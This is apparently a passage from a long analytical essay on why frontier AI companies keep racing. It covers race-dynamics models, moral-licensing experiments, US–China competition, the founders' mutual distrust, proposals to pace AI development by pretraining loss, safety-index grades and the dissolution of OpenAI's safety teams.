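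The problem gets worse when several companies reason this way. Suppose three companies are equally careful, so the risk is 15% whichever of them leads, but each believes it is 10% if it leads and 20% if another company does. Each company that joins the first also adds 3 points of risk by speeding up the race. The first builds alone, so the total risk is 15%. The second expects an even chance of leading and calculates a benefit of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. That is more than the 3 points it adds, so it joins. The third expects a one-in-three chance, calculates a benefit of 3.3 points, and joins too. Neither company's entry brings the benefit it calculated, and together they raise the total risk to 21%.

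Neither of the later companies made a mistake in arithmetic. Each company has reasons to think it is the most careful, from its founders' motives to its safety staff, but at most one of the three can be more careful than both of the others. A company that really is the most careful may be right to join, but the other two believe just as sincerely that they are.

### What a race does to careful companies

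The formula treats a company's carefulness as fixed, but in a well-known model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), it depends on the competition. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and extends it to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make.

In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as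 much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Every team then chooses its best response to what the others do. The model covers three situations, in which teams know every team's capability, only their own, or not even their own.

When the teams know everything, the most capable one cuts safety just enough to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Call its lead in capability Δ and its safety level S. The runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety level below S − Δ, so it can expect a payoff of at most about S − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × S, where e is the share of the payoff a team loses when a rival wins. These payoffs are equal when S = Δ/e. The leader chooses that safety level, up to the maximum of 1, so when its lead is below e, a smaller lead means less safety.

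When the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), again capped at 1. At maximum enmity, these two rules give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | μ = 1, teams know nothing | μ = 1, teams know everything | μ = 4, teams know nothing | μ = 4, teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 0% | 32% |
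| 5 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |

The risk is lower when μ is 4 because skill then counts for more and skimping on safety gains a team less. Extra teams generally raise the risk because they make it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. More surprisingly, knowing rivals' progress can raise it too, since a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut precautions that an uninformed team lacks. AI companies publish benchmark scores with almost every release, so the real race is probably closer to the case where teams know each other's progress.

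These percentages follow from the model's units and are not forecasts. The model's teams can't stay out of the race, make agreements or learn safety methods from each other, so it can't represent Anthropic's race to the top. But it does show how a company could join with a risk of 10% and then see that risk rise. If rivals force the company to cut corners, r_us rises towards r_them, and the benefit that justified joining shrinks.

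A newer model also attributes most of the problem to competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three frontier companies and takes its main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period of rapid AI progress lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. In a more optimistic case, it falls from 25% to 10%. These inputs are illustrative too. In every reported case, removing the contest between the companies before changing anything else closes most of the gap between racing and coordinated development. On this account, making individual companies more conscientious would help less than reducing the prize they compete for.

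### When the excuse is true

Economists have tested the weak version in the laboratory. Falk and colleagues offered students in Bonn €10 to let a healthy young mouse die. Anyone who refused got nothing, and the mouse would live for about two years in good conditions. The students first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. (These were surplus laboratory mice that would all have died without the experiment, as the students learned afterwards.)

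Of the 124 students who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing each other's choices, and one taker was enough to kill all eight of the group's mice. In the groups, 58.6% took the money. That share was only moderately higher, but every group had at least one taker, so all the groups' mice died.

The researchers attribute the change to students' beliefs about being pivotal, meaning that their own choice would decide the outcome. A student was pivotal only if the other seven all refused the money. The less likely students thought this was, the more often they took the €10.

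The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where the charity got €120 only if all eight gave, 58.3% kept it, and no group made a donation.

At least two people in each of those groups kept the money, so all 120 participants could have said, correctly, that their own decision to give would have changed nothing. The charity still lost €1,800, though about 60% of people gave when the decision was theirs alone. The replaceability claim can therefore be true of each person in a group and still help produce a result that most of them would have avoided alone.

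People greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal, so they had not talked themselves into feeling powerless. Outside observers, whom the researchers paid for accurate guesses, made similar estimates. When the groups repeated the exercise after learning that the donation had failed, their beliefs became more accurate and more of them used the excuse, with the share who kept the money rising to 70.8%.

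In another version, the members of 30 groups chose one at a time, and each person saw what the earlier ones had done. Once someone had kept the money, almost everyone after them did too, and 28 of the 30 groups lost the donation. A company that starts building AI today is in a similar position to the later participants, since others have been building it for years.

But an extra taker did no further harm to mice that were already going to die, whereas an extra AI developer can speed up the race. Participants also couldn't claim to kill the mice more carefully than the next person would. The experiments therefore show how the weak version of the claim affects behaviour, but not whether a careful company does some good by taking part.

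Some people didn't accept the excuse even when it was true. In the mouse groups, 17.9% of those who were certain their choice wouldn't matter still refused the money. They may have thought that some acts are wrong even if someone else would do them. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who served six years in prison for his part in the Enron fraud, later rejected the excuse for the same reason. He said the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that using this as an excuse was like excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it. A lab can reply that murder is certain harm, while building AI carefully is a gamble that might prevent harm. The reply is fair, but it depends on the gamble being a good one, which brings the argument back to the formula.

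People may also rely on this excuse less when they agree that an act is wrong. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), participants could forgo a profitable but unethical deal, knowing that a competitor might make it instead. A 2017 working paper by Bartling and Özdemir reported that people used the excuse only when no social norm condemned the selfish choice. The 2023 article is more cautious and says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

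Other evidence is less encouraging. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) describes a market experiment by another team in which moral behaviour collapsed completely, although the participants agreed with a norm against what they were doing. In the paper's own survey, 2,414 Germans chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train ticket. For a random fifth of them, one choice had real consequences, either a payment to them or a donation to a climate charity. Some respondents read that the plane would take off anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In preliminary results, this made people more likely to choose the flight and led them to think that selfish choices were more common.

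Frontier AI has no settled norm like the one that seemed to restrain people in the first study. Some outsiders condemn the work and many admire it, so the excuse that someone else will build it probably has more influence in frontier AI than it would in a trade that almost everybody thought was wrong.

### China

The claim about China involves a prediction that Chinese companies can reach the frontier, a prediction that they would keep going if American companies slowed down, and a judgement that the world would be worse off if Chinese companies led.

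Chinese companies are close enough to be serious competitors. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek, then the best-known Chinese lab, had nearly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. He had a commercial interest in the question, but he was arguing for export controls and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the American lead. In 2026 the most capable models were still American. A pause of several years would erase a lead of several months, but there is room for short delays, such as the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November 2026.

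OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are one another's closest rivals, and American law could bind all three at once. Competition from China therefore does little to explain why any one of them has to hurry, though it better explains why the United States might hesitate to slow them all.

China's response is harder to predict. Its government signed the declaration on AI risks at Britain's 2023 summit, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI, but neither step committed China to slowing its own companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (June 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, only days before it raised the idea of a pause. This is an academic view from Shanghai, not official policy, but it suggests that a rival abroad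 may see a proposed pause as a way to protect a lead if the company proposing it stands to gain.

The judgement that a Chinese lead would be worse combines the danger that people lose control of the technology with the danger that a government uses it to dominate them. Someone who fears authoritarian rule has a reason to prefer an American lead. But a system that its developers can't control is dangerous whichever country builds it. For that danger, r_them is higher than r_us only if Chinese developers are less careful, and opposition to the Chinese government is not evidence that they are.

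Racing could also make an American lead less safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers need to make progress on safety, to be able to tell when their systems are about to outgrow that progress, and to be able to hold back when that happens. A race removes the ability to hold back. It also shortens the time researchers have to study systems at each level of capability, and gives companies a reason to put people and computing power into keeping ahead instead of into safety. Supporters of racing are betting that less safety research in total will be enough.

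Another objection is that talk of a race helps to produce one. If American leaders say they must win, Chinese leaders have a reason to speed up, which then seems to confirm the Americans' fear. Military involvement makes this more likely. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A Chinese official who read this would have little reason to see the company's caution as separate from American strategy.

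In the race model, such hostility raises e, the enmity between teams. For two fully informed teams with μ = 1, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%, without any change in their technology. Secrecy makes enmity harder to reduce, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks.

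But American rhetoric can't be the whole cause. Chinese companies also want customers, and their government would have economic and military reasons to support them even if no American had ever mentioned a race. Softer language might reduce the pressure somewhat, but it wouldn't end the competition.

### If only the careful stop

Anthropic gave the companies' best reply when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Appeals for restraint work only on people willing to listen, and the developers who stop because they fear a catastrophe are the most likely to have taken precautions.

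*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is critical of racing, but it supplies some of the evidence for the argument that someone else will build it. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were far from the frontier, but that could change as the technology gets cheaper. Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the one with the lowest estimate of the danger may go ahead when all the others would have waited, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

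The argument that someone else will build it is stronger for a company that already leads than for one deciding whether to enter. In the invented example, joining was justified only if it added less than 4 points of risk. Suppose it added 5, so the company should have stayed out. Ten years later, its methods have spread and its investors have funded competitors, so closing down would slow the race only enough to remove 1 point of risk. Closing would also lose the 4-point reduction in risk that came from the company's chance of leading. Risk would rise by 3 points overall, so the company could be right to stay even though it was wrong to join.

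The argument that someone else will build it is uncomfortable because any company that made the race worse can cite the state of the race as its reason for continuing. The argument also works only if the company, after years of competition, is still more careful than the rivals that would take its place.

But instead of closing down or carrying on at full speed, a company can offer to slow down if its rivals do, and it can support laws that would make them. The fear that the least cautious developers will catch up is a strong argument only against stopping alone. If anything, a company with that fear has more reason than most to want pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast AI advances. Pacing is difficult, according to Scientific American, because rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, and no treaty obliges them to. An American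 law could deal with the competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To cover Chinese developers as well, the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on a limit and let each other check that their data centres were keeping to it.

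## Why does each company see its rivals as worse?

The strong version of the replaceability claim requires a rival that would build AI less carefully. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had a particular rival in mind, often a particular person.

### Companies founded in distrust

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. In another email, from February 2016, Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind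 won.

OpenAI's founders soon had similar fears about one another. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit arm, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his worry about Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, creating an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they didn't want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman they couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left OpenAI's board the following year.

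Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Global News describes Anthropic's founders as a breakaway group who pledged a more safety-centred approach. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that anyone who works for an insincere leader is contributing to something bad.

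Musk started xAI in 2023. That April he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie, and that Google's co-founder Larry Page hadn't taken AI safety seriously. He promised a "third option" that would seek the truth.

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes this history as a chain in which each company exists to stop the one before it from winning. He says xAI was founded to counter Anthropic, which doesn't match Musk's stated targets, but the rest of the chain is roughly right. DeepMind is the exception because it had no comparable rival when it started. Even so, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that its founders had spent years seeking more independence from Google after selling the company to it.

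Lawyers chose these emails for the court record to embarrass the other side, so the selection probably exaggerates how much the founders thought about rivals. The emails are still better evidence than recent interviews, because the founders wrote them privately and years before the lawsuit. When the case came to trial in spring 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #167* that the witnesses were mostly going over known events, though now under oath.

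### A comparison that carries the argument

This looks like the selective comparison that Grandy found among exotic dancers, who looked down on other clubs much as OpenAI's founders looked down on Google. But a dancer who stopped believing her club was better would still have her wages and her other reasons for taking the job. A lab that stopped believing it was safer than its rivals would lose its safety argument for leading, since by the formula for joining the race it would then speed up development without making it more careful. The benefits of AI might still justify building it, but they would not explain why this company should lead.

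The companies also compare themselves by different criteria. Anthropic emphasizes catastrophic risk, Altman warns about a few people controlling the technology, and Musk stresses truthfulness. Each company tends to do best by its own criterion, so all three can feel superior without getting any facts wrong. These are all serious concerns, so a founder may have chosen the criterion before the company.

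In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertisements in chatbots, which OpenAI was about to introduce. Altman called the commercials dishonest and wrote on X that Anthropic wanted to control what people do with AI, and that "one authoritarian company" couldn't bring about a good future by itself. A few weeks later, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. The Information reported that Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's account of the deal was "straight up lies". After the memo leaked, Amodei apologized for its tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views.

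Amodei is more restrained in his essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he objects to leaving AI to "authoritarian powers", not to other American companies.

In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but by May he was speaking well of the company and its motives. Zvi Mowshowitz noted the change in the same week that Anthropic leased Colossus 1, a large data centre, from Musk's company SpaceX. Mowshowitz suspected that SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, was losing interest in frontier models. Anthropic was therefore becoming less of a competitor and more of a customer. Musk may have learned something that changed his mind, but the lease payments may also have made it easier for him to think well of Anthropic.

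### Zarkesh's letter

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) described how this kind of distrust can sustain itself inside a company whose staff mean well. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training AI to operate a computer, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He quit in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He then had, by his count, hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists. He dated the letter November 26 and updated it on December 1.

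In the letter, Zarkesh says that Anthropic was founded on a sincere premise, that it selects for altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He argues that people who sincerely think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good will see keeping it ahead as a way of doing good. A safety measure that would make the company lose its position then seems morally as well as commercially harmful. Zarkesh says he gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

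He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first, Anthropic wasn't sure it should do research to make AI more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually, he writes, it came to favor progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also lists safety policies that gave way to competition. One is the old commitment to pause alone under certain conditions. Another is a decision, later reversed, to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company doesn't store what a business customer sends to a model.

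Zarkesh argues that much of Anthropic's justification for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Thinking better of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, would make its own acceleration harder to defend, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. He believes individuals face the same pressure. People who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm, and they can end up in a position where "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He says he didn't see the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

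Anthropic's rivals did give some reason to think better of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Days later, Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay on the need to slow down. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he promised to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Musk replied only, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither man had endorsed the full plan, so a sceptic at Anthropic could reasonably have waited to see what they did.

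Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research on alignment, working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. He also praises its "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", including the outside evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of researchers to safety work. But he finds the company's overall effect hard to justify. He thinks it sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. It also helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on the output of Anthropic's, a technique called distillation. And he thinks its hostility toward competitors and China has hindered cooperation.

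Zarkesh's explanation doesn't by itself show that Anthropic is wrong about its rivals, because a company with an incentive to distrust a competitor may also have good reasons to distrust it. He joined after the early stages of the strategy he describes, and as an infrastructure lead he wouldn't have been present for every decision about it. Having left, he also has an incentive to conclude that leaving was right. But he worked at Anthropic for nearly two years, and he is describing a pressure he felt himself, which outsiders could only guess at.

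The letter also shows a difficulty in Anthropic's strategy. If the race to the top succeeds, the safety gap between Anthropic and its rivals shrinks, which weakens the safety argument for keeping Anthropic ahead. An employee who believes in the race to the top should therefore welcome signs that OpenAI is becoming more careful, but Zarkesh says they made him uncomfortable.

He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should close. He thinks it can justify its existence without a low opinion of its competitors, because it is now well placed to help the labs agree on a pace of development, which would require trust between them. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) highlights the related point that setting an example has less effect on organizations that don't trust the company setting it.

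Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the letter directly, but it responded within days to an OpenAI disclosure that Zarkesh had called an "olive branch".

### Two proposals and a graph

On November 22, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining loss over time in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the published figure is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of that average.

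PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* gives the figure as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for recent models. If the figure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. This improvement is more significant than it may sound, since Pachocki reported that a model at around 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

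Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. He didn't propose a first limit or a date. According to Mint's *Explained*, he admitted several weaknesses in the measure. Labs test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made recent models much more capable.

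Labs guard these numbers because they show competitors how far along a company is. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback but said the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed it, and he linked to Amodei's September essay. Zarkesh was impressed that OpenAI had published its numbers without any assurance that others would do the same, but he thought OpenAI might expect a limit based on loss to work in its favour.

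Eight days later, on November 30, the leaders of both companies published essays about slowing down. Amodei proposed American legislation with five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) both summarize:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
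- A government body or approved outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

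The waiting period is meant to give human researchers time to study each new model before it helps build another. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They argued that a system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. A model's loss, combined with other tests, would help define the thresholds. The main question at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

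Both proposals would make further progress depend on safeguards, and in both, competition is the reason a single company's restraint isn't enough. Amodei's is more detailed and relies on law, while Altman and Brockman wrote about shared standards and left enforcement open. In an X post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called their proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

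Altman and Brockman complained of having to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and said that OpenAI's pause in September had hurt its competitive position. They also rejected a race that ends with a single winner, which an Anthropic employee could read as a criticism, though it could apply to any company. They didn't mention Anthropic or Amodei, or discuss a waiting period. The two essays came out on the same day, so neither could be a reply to the other.

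Anthropic's treatment of the loss figures is a better test, because those figures were already public. Several people who work on AI safety had urged other labs to follow OpenAI's example, and Microsoft had done so. thezvi wrote that Anthropic preferred tests of what models can do but hadn't named a concrete alternative measure. He also offered an innocent explanation for its silence. Anthropic had just gone public, and he thought the legal restrictions that follow might prevent it from publishing before December 14.

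On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its founders, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it he released Anthropic's own loss curve, called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He wrote that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete pacing system would have to address them. He also pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code.

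Zarkesh had predicted that Anthropic would find it hard to trust its competitors and could come up with reasonable arguments against almost any way of pacing. Kaplan's response counts against the first prediction, since Anthropic returned the gesture within two weeks. The response also raised objections, which fits the second prediction, but they are weak evidence of bias. Pachocki had listed similar weaknesses in his own proposal, and Zarkesh himself called loss a very rough indicator of the harm a model can cause.

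Publishing a graph is also much easier than accepting a limit. The companies will face a harder test when someone proposes a numerical limit that would stop one of them before the others. Their record with evaluators gives some reason for caution. Both companies promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, but thezvi reports that neither has fully provided it, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

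### How much of the distrust is deserved?

Some of the distrust is based on documented events. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever, who was a director at the time of the removal, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also testified that after the removal there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which he opposed. Some people close to OpenAI's board evidently thought Anthropic might be more trustworthy.

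That evidence has limits too. Sutskever acknowledged that he got much of the memo's material secondhand from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Altman returned within days, and a law firm's review later concluded that his conduct hadn't required his removal. OpenAI's critics can also say that it dropped its promise to help a careful rival, but Anthropic gave up one of its own commitments when it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy.

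Concerns about xAI are easier to check. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, that same week without a safety report, and didn't publish one until August. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. Although they worked for competitors, anyone could confirm that the report was missing.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that compares the companies. A panel of outside experts reviews evidence in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing human extinction. Each company receives a grade and a score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

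| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− (0.98) |

Anthropic came first both times, so its staff have some independent support for thinking it is more careful than its rivals. But its lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 to 0.36 points in five months, and in December the two received the same letter grade. In both editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe, the danger the founders gave as their reason for not leaving AI to someone else.

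The index relies on public documents and a voluntary survey, so it rewards companies that publish a lot, and it can't show whether companies follow their policies when nobody is watching. The institute chooses the criteria and the panel, and it has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. It doesn't seem to favour its donors, since Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and his company xAI still got a D. The grades also predate anything the companies did in 2026. The scores don't measure the probability of disaster, and nobody knows how much, if at all, a difference of 0.36 points changes the risk.

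In the December grades, the gap between Anthropic and xAI or Meta was about four times the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Chinese companies scored close to xAI and Meta. This suggests that an Anthropic employee who imagines xAI, Meta or a Chinese company in the lead has a much stronger case for staying ahead than one who imagines OpenAI or Google there. But OpenAI and Google are Anthropic's closest competitors and the most likely to lead if Anthropic doesn't.

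## Do safety teams make everyone else's work feel acceptable?

Staff at a frontier lab can find reassurance in having colleagues who work on safety. An engineer who makes models more capable may worry less if a colleague is testing those models for dangerous abilities.

A safety team can make a company's technology less dangerous. Its existence can also relieve other staff of moral concern about building that technology. The team is a moral buffer if it provides this relief regardless of what it achieves. A moral buffer can still do useful work, so evidence that a team comforts people isn't evidence that it is useless.

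Relying on specialists is usually reasonable. A pilot leaves the engines to mechanics, who can ground the aircraft. If they lost that power and she felt just as safe, her confidence would no longer depend on their work. Under the moral buffer hypothesis, AI staff would similarly stay comfortable with their own work even if the safety team lost its people, computing power or influence over releases.

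The relief does harm only if it changes what people do, for example by keeping them in jobs they would otherwise leave or stopping them from objecting to a plan. In an invented example, a safety team's work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, while the reassurance it gives raises that chance by 1 point. The company has a moral buffer, but the team still lowers the risk by 1 point overall.

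In research on dirty work, "social buffers" are colleagues who support one another against outsiders' contempt. A moral buffer instead eases a person's own doubts, and safety researchers can provide one without telling colleagues that their work is acceptable. A researcher who is openly frightened of the technology may even be the most reassuring colleague, because her presence suggests that the company takes the danger seriously.

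### The nearest experiments

Psychologists call the tendency to behave worse after doing something good "moral licensing". Kouchaki, in *Vicarious Moral Licensing*, tested whether other people's good behaviour can have the same effect. In several of her five studies, participants learned that members of their own group had made a non-discriminatory hiring choice, and then judged a minority applicant themselves. They were more willing to express prejudice than participants who hadn't been told this. An AI engineer might similarly draw moral credit from colleagues' safety work.

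Later research gives the idea some support. *Taking Close Others' Environmental Behavior Into Account When Striking the Moral Balance?* (2018) reported that people can feel free to do less for the environment when someone close to them behaves in a green way, though they don't try to make up for that person's bad behaviour. If closeness matters, a safety team should reassure people more in a small company, where everyone knows the team, than in one with thousands of employees.

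But moral licensing in general is weaker than its fame suggests. Rotella, Jung and Chinn combined earlier studies, which mostly looked at people's own good deeds, and found a small overall effect of 0.18 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the licensed group would behave worse than a random person from the comparison group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing had no effect.

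Rotella and colleagues also found strong support for the effect only when somebody was observing the participants. They concluded that licensing has more to do with reputation than with how people see themselves. On that account, an AI employee might mention the safety team when a friend asks how they can work at such a company, but feel no calmer in private.

The other research is on employers' good works. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2020), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers in a natural field experiment, so the workers did real work without knowing they were being studied. When they introduced corporate social responsibility, meaning good works beyond the firm's ordinary business, 24% more workers shirked their main duties. Their earlier working paper, with more than 3,000 workers, found a 20% increase. They attributed the increase to moral licensing.

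*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) surveyed full-time American workers and found the reverse. People said they were less willing to lie to an employer that did good works, apparently because they would feel worse about it. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the result shows that an employer's good works can raise its employees' standards as well as lower them.

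None of this evidence comes very close to the AI case. Kouchaki measured prejudice, and List and Momeni's workers cheated the firm that was doing good. The direct equivalent of that cheating at a frontier lab would be an engineer who slacked off because the company had a safety team, which would slow AI down. The moral buffer hypothesis concerns people who work hard and feel better about the result. No known experiment of this kind has been done on AI staff.

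Even if a survey found that engineers at companies with large safety teams were calm about their work, it would be hard to tell whether the teams had reassured them or the companies had attracted people who were already calm. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a field experiment with more than 1,100 job seekers, found that advertising work as socially oriented changes who applies. Staff drawn to a lab by its reputation for safety may have been calm about the work before they joined.

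### What became of OpenAI's teams

OpenAI's history offers a rough test, because the company has repeatedly closed or rearranged the teams its staff might take comfort from. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was a large commitment, but the amount was fixed, so its share would fall to 2% if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold.

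The team reportedly didn't get even that much compute. According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, several senior members left in spring 2024 citing a lack of support, including the missing compute. One of them, co-leader Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The teams that remained or came later have also been unsettled.

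| Team | Main job | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much more intelligent than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Policies to prepare OpenAI and society for AGI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader left |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | OpenAI created it in September 2024 and disbanded it by February 2026 |
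| Safety Systems | Alignment of models and tests for dangerous abilities | OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026, and the head of safety systems left |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and ways to contain them | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

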